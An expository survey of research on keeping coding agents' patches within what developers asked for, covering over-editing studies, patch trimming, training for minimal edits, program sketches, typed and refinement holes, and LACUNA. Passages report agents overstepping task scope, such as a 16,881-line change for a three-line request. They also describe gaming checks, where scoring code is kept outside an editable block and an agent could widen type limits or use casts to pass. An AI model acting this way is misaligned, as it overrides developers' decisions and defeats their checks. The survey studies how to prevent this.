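In one comparison, developers refactored more than agents did, although refactoring seems to be the unrequested edit people most associate with agents. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,691 agent patches for 128 issues in Java projects, after checking that none of the issues was primarily a request for refactoring. It found refactoring in 21.43% of the agents' patches, with an average of 0.66 refactorings per patch, and in 36.72% of the developers' patches, with an average of 1.75. Agents used more kinds of refactoring, 73 against 46, though that may only reflect the much larger number of agent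 patches.

The study's 12 models date from 2024 and 2025 and include GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the rates may not hold for current agents. Some of the refactoring was probably useful. For example, a developer adding pagination might move the code that fetches orders into its own function so that two pages can share it.

A few cases were much worse than average. Tian and colleagues describe one in which the issue asked for the removal of three lines of dead code, and the agent changed 16,881 lines in 89 files. In another, a randomly failing test needed only a longer timeout, but the agent rewrote so much around it that a reviewer asked it to limit the changes to the "absolute minimum".

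*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) traces how one small fix, letting a program's table writer accept an extra option, grew. An agent working alone solved the task in 24 lines. In a second setup, one agent reviewed the work and another criticised the review before the main agent made its changes. The reviewer asked what would happen if a user called the reading function separately, which the task hadn't mentioned, and the critic did not challenge the question. The main agent then added a new reading function and removed a setting that other code relied on. The resulting patch was 32 lines long and failed the tests.

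This is a single case, and the same review process raised the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified from 71.6% to 75.2%. But the case shows how a plausible "what if" question can lead to an edit when nobody checks whether the question is within the task's scope.

Patches that pass the tests often fail human review, but over-editing is only one possible reason. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would reject about half of the agent patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a PR, or pull request, is a proposal to add a patch to a project.) According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 contributions. It adds that many of the rejections were for functional errors,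 including failures to fix the underlying problem. METR notes that the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback. The study shows that passing the tests is a weak standard, but it doesn't show how often maintainers reject a patch for making unneeded changes.

### Asking for smaller patches

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to preserve existing code. When Zhu and colleagues added a clause to their request asking the model to "keep as much of the original code as possible", the average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and it fell in all 50 combinations of model and settings. The share of functions repaired rose by 2.3 percentage points. When Chai and colleagues dropped the instruction to make minimal edits, the precision of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 40 percentage points, and that of GPT-5.1-Codex fell below 20%.

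Luo and colleagues' results for whole projects are less encouraging. Systems whose prompts explicitly asked for minimal patches changed 208.83% more lines than developers did, while systems without that instruction changed 191.39% more. But the systems also differed in their models and ways of working, and some designers may have added the instruction because their system tended to write long patches. Zhu and colleagues changed only the prompt, so their result is more convincing, though it covers only short functions. Goel and colleagues planned to test such prompts on whole projects but did not run the experiment.

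For the web shop, the instruction takes one line and is worth including, but it can't show the agent which parts of the existing code the developer cares about.

### Trimming a finished patch

The harness could also remove unneeded code after the agent finishes. In practice it doesn't have the benchmark's hidden tests, so Goel and colleagues tried three methods that don't need them and graded the results with the stricter check.

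In the first, they stopped the agent as soon as its own tests passed. This changed very little because the agent had already written most of the unneeded code by then.

In the second, the self-audit, a model had to justify every change in a finished patch and drop the ones it couldn't. This was usually the same model that had written the patch. Of the code blocks the models dropped, 65.7% were unneeded, but the models found only 35.5% of all unneeded blocks. The audit broke 1.8% of the patches.

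In the third, a program reverted each block in turn and left it out if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed. This pruning removed 67.3% of the unneeded blocks, but more than half of what it removed was needed, and only 89.1% of the patches still solved their task afterwards. It could be used on only 2,495 of 6,724 patches, mostly because the others had no suitable command for running the agent's tests.

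Pruning can remove needed code that the visible tests don't cover. In the web shop, it would probably remove the rule that breaks ties between orders with the same date, because few people write a test for it. A self-audit is safer because the model can explain why the rule is there, but a model that judged the login code to need modernising may also justify that change. A harness could use either method to list doubtful blocks for the developer without deleting anything.

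Two groups built tools that rewrite patches as well as cut them. Luo and colleagues trained a small model on pairs of long and short patches for the same problem. On the output of four repair systems, it reduced the average excess in changed lines from 242.14% to 4.24%. With the shortened patches, one system solved four fewer tasks and the other three solved between four and 24 more. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given only a prompt, also shortened the patches, but each system then solved 29 to 44 fewer tasks.

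Tian and colleagues built RefUntangle, a tool that checks whether each refactoring in a patch is necessary and safe, and removes or repairs those that aren't. It raised the share of patches that compile from 19.34% to 38.33%, and 2.79% of the patches that had failed now passed all their tests. In their data, patches with refactorings were less likely to compile, so part of the benefit comes from removing faulty code rather than unwanted code.

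### Training models to edit less

Training may be one source of unnecessary edits. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to repair Python functions and rewarded it only for correct results. The model learned to reach correct answers by rewriting more. The share of functions it repaired on the first attempt rose from 86.28% to 89.82%, but the share it repaired without changing more lines than necessary fell from 60.67% to 47.44%.

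They then lowered the reward for correct repairs that were large compared with the model's other correct attempts at the same problem. They applied this penalty only once the model was solving a problem often enough, so that it wouldn't learn to leave bugs alone. With this reward, the model repaired 91.19% of the functions, including 81.62% of all functions that it repaired without excess lines.

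*PAFT* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead lined up the broken and fixed versions of each training program and gave extra weight to the tokens that appear in both, so that the model learns to copy what already works. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised the rate of first-attempt repairs by up to 65.6% and cut the average edit size by up to 32.6%.

Training a model on examples of minimal repairs works less well than training it by reward when the bugs are of unfamiliar kinds. Zhu and colleagues' example-trained model repaired 93.2% of bugs of the kinds it had trained on, but only 45.8% of bugs of other kinds. A model they trained by reward repaired 78.2% of the unfamiliar bugs, with an average excess of just 0.050.

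All three groups used small models and mostly local bugs, so it is unclear how well the results apply to the largest models and to new features. Rewarding small edits could even be harmful for feature requests. Adding pagination, for example, may require changes in several files, and a model that has learned to change as little as possible might miss one.

### Unneeded and unrequested edits

All these methods compare a patch with the tests, the smallest known repair, or what the developers happened to write, rather than with the request. They can therefore count an edit as unneeded even though the developer asked for it. If the request had been "add pagination and update the help page", a comparison with the tests would count the new help text as unneeded because no test checks it.

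The tests may also require something that nobody requested. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, an analysis of coding benchmarks, says that tests from real projects can be too strict because they were written to check one particular change. For example, a test might check for a field called "next_page" in the server's reply. The block that adds this field would count as needed, even though the request doesn't mention the field and another name would work as well.

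Human judgments could show how closely unneeded edits match unrequested ones. Goel and colleagues prepared 80 code blocks for people to label as required or excessive, but have not yet collected the labels. As a substitute, they checked whether unneeded blocks lie outside the functions that the developers had changed. Only 43% do, and the rest are inside them. Still, being unneeded predicts that a block lies outside those functions better than the block's size does.

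The gap is widest when one line does both the requested work and something else. In the web shop, the line that limits the order list to fifty orders may also cut the accounting export short. Reverting it removes the pagination, so the tests fail and the line counts as needed. The patch could score a perfect 1 and still contain the decision that the developer most wanted to make. A test that the export returns every order would expose the problem, but the developer would have to think of the export beforehand to write it.

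## How does a program sketch mark what may be filled?

A program sketch is a partial program in which the developer leaves holes to be filled. The holes set limits before the missing code is written, whereas tests and reviewers check an agent's patch afterward. The technique predates coding agents and originally used a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of exact conditions. Because a solver has no judgment, it is easy to see what marking a gap achieves and what it leaves undecided.

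### Holes and the check they must pass

*Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2013) presents Sketch, a language for programmers who know the general shape of a solution but not the details. The programmer writes `??` wherever a whole number is missing, and a solver finds the number.

The order list contains a detail of this kind. Before showing a page, the server must work out how many orders to skip. The developer knows that each page moves the starting point on by one page size, but not whether to subtract one from the page number or add something afterwards. In Sketch, the developer could write:

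```
int start(int page, int size) {
    return (page - ??) * size + ??;
}

harness void main(int size) {
    if (size >= 1) { assert start(1, size) == 0; }
}
```

The first function is the partial program. Call its two holes a and b, so that

start = (page − a)·size + b

The second function is the specification, a checkable statement of what the finished program must do. Here it requires page 1 to start at item 0, the first order in the list, for every page size of at least 1. (Sketch uses the word "harness" for this function, which has nothing to do with the software around a coding agent.)

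In general, let P be the partial program, h the values for its holes, and P[h] the program with those values filled in. The specification φ(x, P[h]) is true if the filled program behaves correctly on input x. The solver looks for an h that makes the following true:

∃h ∀x φ(x, P[h])

In words, there is one set of fills that works for every input. Because the fills are fixed before the input is chosen, the solver can't use one a and b for pages of ten orders and another pair for pages of five. Solar-Lezama compares this to a game against an adversary who picks the inputs and tries to make the program fail.

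"Every input" has a practical limit. Sketch checks all inputs up to a bound that the programmer sets, and guarantees nothing beyond it.

### How the solver finds a fill

Some sketches have more than 2³⁰⁰ possible fills, so the solver can't try them all. It uses a method called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, which works from a short list of test inputs:

1. Put one random input on the list.
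2. Find fills that satisfy the specification for every input on the list. If there are none, report that the sketch has no solution.
3. Search for an input on which the filled program fails.
4. If there is no such input, return the program. Otherwise, add the failing input (the counterexample) to the list and go back to step 2.

Suppose the first input is a page size of 10. The specification then requires

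(1 − a)·10 + b = 0

Many pairs satisfy this, including a = 1, b = 0 and a = 2, b = 10. Say the solver picks a = 2, b = 10. This program works on every page as long as pages hold ten orders, because (page − 2)·10 + 10 is the same as (page − 1)·10. But a page size of 5 refutes it. Page 1 would start at (1 − 2)·5 + 10 = 5, so staff would never see the first five orders. The solver adds this input to the list, which gives a second condition:

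(1 − a)·5 + b = 0

Subtracting the second condition from the first leaves (1 − a)·5 = 0, so a must be 1 and b must be 0. This program works for every page size, so the solver returns start = (page − 1)·size.

Two tests were enough to determine a formula that must work for any page size. The method relies on a few tests usually being enough, and Solar-Lezama argues that, for most sketches, a few inputs cover the common case and all the awkward ones. In one experiment, the solver filled in lookup tables totalling 32,768 bits for the encryption standard AES. It took 655 rounds and about an hour, and the resulting code ran less than 10% slower than a hand-optimised version. The method does worst when each input gives information about only one hole. For example, a sketch that adds two small numbers by looking up the answer in an initially empty table needed one round for every possible input.

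The specification for the order list covers only page 1, but the finished formula is also correct for page 7 because the developer's fixed code already advances by one page size per page.

### Wider holes

A hole can also stand for a piece of code. In Sketch, a generator defines the set of fragments that may fill a hole. The programmer can list alternatives, such as sorting by order date or by order number, or leave open how many times to repeat a step. Solar-Lezama's *The Sketching Approach to Program Synthesis* also describes a block of statements that the solver may put in any order.

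A programmer can define a generator once and use it in several places, and the solver may fill each use differently, whereas a hole in an ordinary function gets a single fill for the whole program. If the web shop's order list and customer list took their sort column from a generator, they could sort by different columns. If they took it from an ordinary function with no arguments, they would have to sort by the same column.

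Many tools combine a specification with limits on the form of the code. *Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, by Alur, Bodik and colleagues, gives these tools a common definition. The developer supplies a formula φ that describes how an unknown function f must behave, and a grammar, a set of rules that determines the set L of allowed expressions. The tool must find an expression e in L that makes φ true for all inputs when it replaces f.

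In one of their examples, f takes two whole numbers and must satisfy

f(x, y) = f(y, x) and f(x, y) ≥ x

Suppose a tool must write a function that returns the larger of x and y. It has no solution if the grammar allows only x, y, constants and sums, but it can find one if the grammar allows comparisons and "if" expressions instead of sums. *Language to Specify Syntax-Guided Synthesis Problems* (Raghothaman and Udupa, 2018) defines a file format that keeps the grammar separate from the conditions on behaviour, so a developer can tighten one without changing the other.

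The looser the grammar, the more the specification has to cover. Suppose the developer replaces the whole formula for the starting point with one hole, which the solver may fill with any expression built from page, size, whole numbers, addition, subtraction and multiplication. Now start = 0 passes, since page 1 does start at item 0, but every page would show the same orders. To exclude this, the developer has to add that each page starts where the last one ended:

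start(page + 1, size) = start(page, size) + size

Together, the two rules force start = (page − 1)·size for every page from 1 onwards. To get the right formula, the developer must either leave less of the code open or specify more of its behaviour.

Wide holes can also make the tool fail. *What's Decidable about Syntax-Guided Synthesis?* (Caulfield, Rabe and colleagues, 2015) proved that for several common kinds of logic, no algorithm can always either find an allowed expression that works or show that none exists. Sketch avoids this by bounding both the fills and the inputs. Checking whether a given fill obeys the grammar is much easier, so a tool can reliably enforce a boundary even when it can't find a good fill inside it.

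### When several fills pass

Suppose the developer also leaves the default page size open, which applies whenever a caller doesn't name one:

```
int default_size = ??;
```

The specification requires a page size of at least 1 and requires page 1 to start at item 0 whatever the size. It doesn't set a default, so the solver can pick any positive number. It could pick 1, which would show staff a single order at a time, or a million, which would bring back the slow page. The accounting export doesn't set a page size either, so it would stop after whatever number the solver picked and still meet the specification.

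Solar-Lezama briefly describes a similar case, in which a function with three holes must return a value between 2x + y and 2x + y + 2. The expressions 2x + y, 2x + y + 1 and 2x + y + 2 all pass, but the solver returns the first without indicating that there are others. The method stops once it finds one working fill, often before it has ruled out the remaining candidates.

The hole for a and the hole for the default page size look identical in the code. The specification leaves only one possible value for a, so the solver just calculates it. The default page size is a design decision, which the solver makes arbitrarily. A sketch specifies where the tool may write, but not who decides among the fills that pass. It also doesn't show whether the developer meant to delegate the default or just forgot to specify it. A tool could detect such choices by ruling out its first answer and searching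 again. A second answer that behaves differently might be a reason to ask the developer.

Alur and colleagues suggest giving every expression a cost and returning the lowest-cost one that passes. The obvious cost is length, which is useful if the aim is fast code but has no bearing on how many orders staff like to see at once. Solar-Lezama lists such preferences among the open problems. A hash table, for example, works correctly with any hash function, but programmers want one that spreads the entries evenly. Some programs are also easier to read than others. If the developer wants the order list to show twenty-five entries at once, like the customer list, writing 25 is simpler than devising a cost that leads to it.

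### Marked blocks for language models

If a language model fills the hole, the hole can be a whole function or more. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a model repeatedly rewrites one function inside a fixed program. The user also supplies a scoring function, and the system gives the best-scoring versions back to the model as examples to improve on.

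Romera-Paredes and colleagues used FunSearch on the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in an n-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The fixed code starts with an empty set and keeps adding the point with the highest priority, skipping any that would complete a line. The model writes only the function that assigns priorities, so a bad function produces a small set but never an invalid one. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any previously known. The researchers acknowledge that fixed code may rule out some good programs. They still got better results with it, because the model didn't have to recreate the known parts and had fewer chances to make mistakes.

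*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) extended this from functions of 10 to 20 lines to entire files with hundreds of lines. The user puts a pair of comment lines around each block that the system may change, and everything else stays fixed. Unlike a hole in Sketch, a block already contains working code, which may be very crude, and the model proposes replacements. In Google Cloud's tutorial for AlphaEvolve, the scoring code is outside the marked block, so the model can't raise its score by changing that code.

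Where the markers go determines which decisions the model can make. Google Cloud's *Define the search space and decision variables* gives the example of a program that makes predictions from data. If the block between the markers contains the whole routine that builds the predictive model, AlphaEvolve can switch to a different method. If it contains only the step that transforms the input data, the method stays the same. The page also recommends putting the lines that load external libraries inside the block if any library will do, and outside it if the code must stick to one. In Python, however, code inside the block could still load another library, so this placement doesn't enforce the restriction unless something checks for it.

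Code in the block can also change how the fixed code behaves without changing its text, because both run in the same program. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* tells users to inspect each candidate before running it, and to reject any that use certain commands, such as those that run text as code or change parts of an object by name. A separate check has to restrict what the edited code may do, because the markers only restrict what the model may edit. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), a mathematics paper that used AlphaEvolve, describes a narrower design in which the block is a function that receives a fixed list of numbers and returns a rank, with no other effect on the program.

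AlphaEvolve's scores rank the fills that pass, which Sketch's yes-or-no check can't do. The ranking makes the choice among them less arbitrary, but only for qualities that the developer thought to score. If the developer scored the order page on loading time alone and put the default page size in the block, the highest-scoring fill would probably show one order per page. AlphaEvolve can also use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to define, such as simplicity, but that model then has to interpret the developer's preferences.

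Similar markers can help a reviewer find an agent's changes without limiting where the agent can make them. DeepEvolve, a system described in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), instructs its coding agent to put markers around its own changes whenever it edits code outside an existing block.

### Sketches that the agent writes

A coding agent can also write the sketch itself and leave the holes to a search program. Gumin, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this agentic sketching in *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search*. They used it to write short programs that control characters in 14 simple games. The agent writes a program with one hole, sets a maximum size for the fill, and can list patterns that aren't worth trying. The search program then builds every remaining expression of the right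 kind up to that size, plays the game with each one, and returns the best. The agent can keep the result or rewrite the sketch and search again.

Each method had 20 minutes per game. With the score for search alone set to 1.00, the agent alone averaged 0.76 and the combination 1.23.

| Method | Average score | Programs tested per game |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent alone | 0.76 | about 540 |
| Search alone | 1.00 | about 2 million |
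| Agentic sketching | 1.23 | about 171,000 |

The agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, often settled on a narrow idea too early when it worked alone. In one game, a mouse presses a button to make cheese appear. The search found that the mouse should keep pressing until there was plenty of cheese before collecting any, which the agent had missed. Exhaustive search was practical because the programs were short, the language was small and a simulator could score every attempt.

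In the web shop, an agent could write the formula for the starting point with two holes and let a solver fill them. This would prevent the arithmetic slip that repeats the last order of page 1 on page 2. But the agent would choose what to leave open and could change that choice at any time, so the holes would limit the solver rather than the agent. An agent-written sketch would work as a boundary only if the developer approved it first and the agent then left the fixed parts alone.

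### Grammars enforced while the model writes

A solver considers only the fills that its grammar allows, whereas a language model can write anything. Output that breaks the grammar can be rejected afterwards or prevented with a mask. The model picks one token at a time according to a set of probabilities, and the mask sets the probability of every token that would break the grammar to zero.

An ordinary grammar can require a name at a certain point, but it can't require that the name exist in the program. *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) solves this with decode-time grammars, which the software builds while the model is writing. When the model reaches a hole, the software looks up which names are available there, such as the variables declared so far or the columns in the database, and allows only those.

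Suppose the model is writing the line that sorts the orders, and the table has columns called order_number, order_date and delivery_date. An ordinary grammar would accept "created_on", which doesn't exist, while a decode-time grammar would allow only the three real names. The developer can also control how much the model decides by making the hole accept any word, any existing column, any column that holds a date, or only order_date.

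When the model could choose column names freely in one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, all 90 database queries named a column that didn't exist. Their method makes such names impossible. The share of queries that returned the right result rose from 76% to 100%, while output was 10.6% to 17.8% slower than under standard grammar masking. Better models still need such masks. Without a mask, one of the strongest models they tested repeatedly used a name from a closely related programming language because that name was common and looked right.

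The guarantee covers only whether the names exist. If the hole accepts any date column, both order_date and delivery_date would pass, and the model would choose between them. Zhang and colleagues deliberately leave such choices to the model, along with the algorithm and the purpose of the query. A language model will probably choose more sensibly than a solver that returns the first value it finds, but the grammar doesn't show whether the developer meant to delegate the choice.

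### What a sketch demands of the developer

The fixed code and the specification are both easy to get wrong. Solar-Lezama reports that programmers often forget to list a choice that the solution needs. In a sketch for reversing a list, for example, many would leave out the empty value that marks the list's end. The solver then finds no solution, and locating the mistake can be harder than debugging an ordinary program. For programs that manipulate data structures, programmers also had to write a lot of routine code before the solver could be useful.

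Writing a good scoring function can take even longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led to valid solutions. Their problems were much harder than pagination, but developers also learn what they want by looking at results. The developer who asked for pagination on a meme page objected to infinite scroll only after seeing it.

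These tools need more than a request such as "add pagination to the order list". Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* says that the system is not a general-purpose assistant for developers and can't turn a plain-language description into working code. It needs a program that already works and a way to measure improvement. The API reference recommends first using an ordinary coding agent, which AlphaEvolve's markers do not limit, to fix faults in the starting program and the scoring code.

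The other difficulty is edits that nobody foresaw, such as updating a page that calls the order list in the old way. Suppose the developer put holes only in the order list's file. If the specification covers that page, the solver correctly reports that there is no solution, but it doesn't identify the line that should have been a hole. If the specification doesn't cover the page, the solver returns a program that breaks it.

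Opening whole files would avoid this, but would also let the agent rewrite anything in them. Google Cloud advises AlphaEvolve users to fix as many of the hard constraints in the code as they can, but not to narrow the search so far that little is left to discover. For ordinary programming, the developer would need a way to add holes as the work proceeds, perhaps by letting the agent propose a line to open and explain why it has to change.

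A full sketch is most practical for a small, well-understood piece of code, such as the formula for the starting point. For the rest of the patch, the developer needs limits that take less work to write. Many programs already contain such limits, because their types restrict which values can go in each place.

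## What can a typed hole allow or forbid?

A type describes the kind of value a piece of code produces, such as a whole number, some text or a list of orders. In many languages, a type checker compares types before the program runs and rejects mismatches, such as passing text to a function that needs a number. Developers already write types for their own benefit, so using them to set a boundary takes much less extra work than writing a sketch.

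A typed hole is a marked place in a program with a known expected type and a known set of names that the fill may use. Here is a simplified function for the order list in Scala, a language with a strict type checker:

```
def orderPage(orders: List[Order], page: Int): List[Order] =
    val pageSize: Int = ?
    orders.drop((page - 1) * pageSize).take(pageSize)
```

The function takes all the orders and a page number, skips the earlier pages and returns the orders for that page. The question mark is the hole. The developer has declared `pageSize` as an `Int`, a whole number, so the fill must have that type. It may use `orders`, `page` and any other name available at that point. Suppose one of those names is `customerPageSize`, the number of entries on each page of the customer list.

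Programming-language researchers write a typed hole as

Γ ⊢ ? : τ

Γ (gamma) is the typing context, a list of the available names and their types, and τ (tau) is the expected type. In words: given the names in Γ, this place needs an expression of type τ. For the page size, that becomes

orders : List[Order], page : Int, customerPageSize : Int ⊢ ? : Int

A fill passes if it uses only names in Γ and has type τ. The type checker would reject "twenty", which is text, and `invoicePageSize`, which doesn't exist at that point in the program. It would accept `customerPageSize`, which is probably the best choice here, and 20, but also 20,000, which brings back the slow page, and −3, which shows no orders. A person or a model has to propose the fill, because a type checker doesn't search for one as the solver for a sketch does.

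### Checking the program before anyone fills the holes

Most programming tools can do little with an unfinished program. *Live Functional Programming with Typed Holes* (Omar, Voysey and colleagues, 2019) cites a finding that about 40% of the edits Java programmers made in one editor left the program text malformed. The paper describes Hazel, an experimental programming environment that puts a hole wherever code is missing. Hazel then type-checks and runs the rest of the program, carrying each hole along as an unknown value.

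In one example, a teacher is writing a program to compute final grades for three students. So far the formula is 30.0 times the homework mark, plus a hole. Hazel runs it anyway and shows 2640.0 + hole, 2280.0 + hole and 2790.0 + hole. Grades should lie between 0 and 100, so the teacher can see that the weight should be 0.30. If Hazel finds an expression of the wrong type, it wraps that expression in a hole too and runs everything else.

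In the web shop, a developer could leave the wording of the "next" button open and still check that page 2 shows the right orders. This helps in setting a boundary because the agent must not change the code around the holes, so any mistake there would remain.

Hazel also records the expected type and typing context of every hole, which amounts to a list of what the program still leaves open. The compiler for Haskell, an older and more widely used language, can report the same information, and *Toward an Agentic Infused Software Ecosystem* (2026) proposes explicit holes for the Bosque language. But a hole restricts its fill only as much as the surrounding code does. If that code doesn't imply a type, Hazel gives the hole an unknown type, and an expression of any type will fit.

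### Narrowing the choice

A refinement type is an ordinary type with a condition attached. Bovel, Kunčak and Odersky (2026), in *First-Class Refinement Types for Scala*, extended the Scala compiler so that developers can write such conditions directly in the code. With their prototype, the developer could declare the page size like this:

```
val pageSize: (Int with pageSize >= 1 && pageSize <= 100) = ?
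```

Now −3 and 20,000 fail, while 20, 25 and 50 still pass. The type reduces the possible values from about four billion to a hundred, but the agent can still choose any of them. If the developer has no preference within that range, this may be the right boundary.

A condition can also refer to other names. If `customerPageSize` is a fixed value, the developer could require `pageSize == customerPageSize`. This leaves only one possible value, so the developer has made the decision and the agent only writes it down.

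The compiler checks a condition before the program runs if it can, but sometimes the value arrives only later. The page number, for example, comes from the address that a member of staff opens in the browser. If the developer required it to be no greater than the number of pages, the code that reads the address would need a check at run time. Bovel and colleagues offer two ways to write this check. If the condition fails, the program can either stop with an error or follow a separate branch. Either way, someone has to decide what happens when a person asks for page 13 of 12, because the type reveals this gap without filling it.

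Types can also restrict non-numerical decisions. If the agent describes the navigation style in free text, it can choose anything. If the developer instead defines a type with two values, `NumberedPages` and `InfiniteScroll`, a hole of that type allows only those two choices. Removing `InfiniteScroll` from the type would have prevented the unwanted scrolling on the meme page. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper about agents that fill typed holes, states the principle as "The richer the type, the tighter the contract." The restriction works only if the rest of the program follows it, since an agent could return `NumberedPages` and then build a scrolling page elsewhere.

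### What a richer type costs

Someone has to think of each condition and write it in a form the checker can read. Full verification by hand takes far more work. *An Introduction to Liquid Haskell* (2017) estimates that writing and proving all the necessary conditions takes five to ten times as much text as the code itself. Liquid Haskell, which adds refinement types to Haskell, automates much of that work. But developers write its conditions in special comments, apart from the ordinary types, and Bovel and colleagues quote a participant in a usability study who felt like "you're doing two things at once". Their Scala extension removes this duplication, though the developer must still decide that 100 is the right limit. If that limit is too low, it would block an agent with a good reason to choose 200.

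Some conditions also depend on unchecked assumptions. Domínguez and Spiwack (2025), in *Refinement-Types Driven Development*, used Liquid Haskell on a routine compiler task, replacing a variable inside a formula. They had the tool assume, without proof, that one helper function always returned an unused name. This saved effort, but if such an assumption is wrong, the tool can accept faulty programs. The Scala prototype likewise assumes that any function used in a condition has no side effects.

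Even a carefully refined type can let a bug through. Domínguez and Spiwack gave a function a type that required every free variable in the formula it returned to come from an allowed set. They then deliberately removed a step that renames clashing variables. The function returned a formula with a different meaning, but Liquid Haskell reported no error because the formula's free variables were all still in the allowed set. The broken rule was about what the program must do before it uses a name, which is hard to express as a property of the result.

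They solved this with an abstract type, one whose values only certain functions can create. The only function that could add a name to the set also did the renaming. The same idea would help with the order list. If `orderPage` accepted only a `SortedOrders` value, and only a function that sorts by date and then by order number could create one, an agent could no longer cut an unsorted list into pages and show the same order twice. The developer would be enforcing the order of steps without writing any logical conditions.

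All of this assumes that the agent can't change the types. An agent that can edit the file could raise the limit from 100 to 100,000, and its fill of 20,000 would then pass. It could also use a cast, which makes the compiler treat a value as having a given type without checking. A typed hole in a codebase therefore needs the same protection as a hole in a sketch, and the harness should reject casts inside it.

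### Types as information for the model

The first experiments that combined typed holes with language models were meant instead to help the model write working code. In 2024, an AI completion tool typically received the code near the developer's cursor and had to guess at definitions in other files. In *Statically Contextualizing Large Language Models with Typed Holes*, Blinn, Li and colleagues (2024) connected a model to Hazel's language server, which gives the editor information about types, definitions and errors.

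For each hole, the language server supplied three things:

- The expected type, with the definitions of all the types it mentioned, the types those mentioned, and so on.
- The names and types of up to ten existing functions that could help produce a value of the expected type.
- A list of errors in the model's answer, which the model could then correct, up to twice.

Blinn and colleagues wrote MVUBench, a benchmark of five small web applications, including a to-do list, a room-booking schedule and a program for painting with emoji. In each one, the model had to write the function that updates the application after a user's action. It started with only the function's name, its type and a one-line comment. OpenAI's GPT-4 made 20 attempts at each application under each condition, and 10 to 15 tests per application checked the results. The researchers then repeated the experiment in TypeScript,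 a popular language for web development. The table shows the average share of tests passed.

| What GPT-4 received | Hazel | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|
| No extra context | 0% | 0% |
| Type definitions | 12% | 53% |
| Type definitions and function headers | 48% | 73% |
| Type definitions, function headers and errors | 76% | 80% |
| All the application code and errors | 79% | 76% |

Function headers without type definitions scored 0% in both languages. A standard text-similarity search, which retrieves code resembling the code near the cursor, reached only 18% in Hazel and 23% in TypeScript, even with error correction. Because a piece of the to-do list contained the words "Model" and "Action", the search kept retrieving it, and GPT-4 sometimes started writing a to-do list in the wrong application.

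The starting point of 0% exaggerates the benefit, as Blinn and colleagues acknowledge, because everyday code often has useful context near the cursor. The applications also came with helper functions that already implemented much of what was needed. Still, the experiment shows that the types contained most of what the model needed to know about the code, though not everything the developer wanted. One attempt at the emoji program cleared a square by putting a different emoji in it. The types allowed this because the program stores both emoji and empty squares as text.

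GPT-4 is now old, and later work has used the same information in several ways. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) applies typing rules as the model writes, much as a grammar mask applies syntax rules. *Large Language Models and Language Server Protocol* (2026) connects a language server to a program verifier for the Eiffel language, so that code-generating commands can return only code the verifier has proved correct against its specification. *SWE-Master* (2026) gives a coding agent language-server tools for navigating a project.

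Current agents may not need a language server to find code. *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (Xu, 2026) reports a small study of three Claude models. When the task was to find the file that needed changing, the strongest model, Opus 4.8, chose plain text search over the language server every time it had both. It used 6% more tokens when it had only the language server.

In another of Xu's tasks, Opus 4.8 had to list every place in a Python project that called a given function. With text search, about a quarter of the places it listed were wrong, and with the language server none were. But it found only about two-thirds of the actual calls with either tool. An agent that changes the order list could therefore easily overlook the accounting export, even with a tool that can locate it.

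The type checker can find such callers even if the agent misses them. Suppose the agent adds a page size to the function that fetches orders. If it makes the page size optional, with a default of fifty, the export's old call still compiles, and the export silently stops at fifty orders. If it makes the page size required, the old call no longer matches the function's type, and the type checker rejects the program until someone changes the export. The agent might still put fifty there, but the choice would appear as a separate line in the patch, where a reviewer can see it.

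### Holes that a model fills while the program runs

In the systems described so far, a person or an agent fills the hole before the program runs. LACUNA, which Zhao and colleagues built as an extension of Scala, leaves the hole in the running program and asks a model for code when execution reaches it. The developer writes the hole as a function call:

```
def agent[T](task: String): T
```

`T` is the expected type and `task` is a request in ordinary language. For example, `agent[Int]("choose a page size for the order list")` must produce a whole number. Each call works as follows:

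1. LACUNA sends the model the request, the expected type, the surrounding source code with the hole marked, and the names available there with their types.
2. The model writes Scala code, which may contain loops, calls to existing functions and further `agent` calls with types of their own.
3. The compiler checks this code as if the developer had written it at that point in the program.
4. If the code passes, it runs and the program continues with the result. If it fails, the model receives the compiler's errors and tries again, up to a limit that the developer can set. After the last failure, the call reports an error to the surrounding program.

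The agent's tools are the functions that the program can call at that point. If the model uses a name that doesn't exist there, or passes text to a tool that needs a number, the compiler rejects the code.

The compiler also accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In the paper's example, a program has a variable called `balance` with the value 100. It asks the agent to subtract 50 and return the new balance as an `Int`, and the model writes:

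```
balance -= 50
s"remaining: $balance"
```

The first line does the subtraction correctly, but the second returns text instead of a number. The compiler rejects both lines before either runs, so the balance is still 100 when the model tries again. In a language such as Python, where such errors usually appear only while the code runs, the subtraction would already have happened, and a second attempt could subtract another 50.

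This protection covers only errors the compiler can detect. If the code passes the check and then loses its network connection halfway through, whatever it has already done is not undone. The check also doesn't catch well-typed mistakes. If the model had subtracted 60 and returned the result as a number, the code would have run.

LACUNA checks ordinary types, so a hole for the page size would accept 20,000. Zhao and colleagues suggest refinement types as the natural next step, which would let a developer ask the agent for a number from 1 to 100.

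### How often the compiler rejects the model's code

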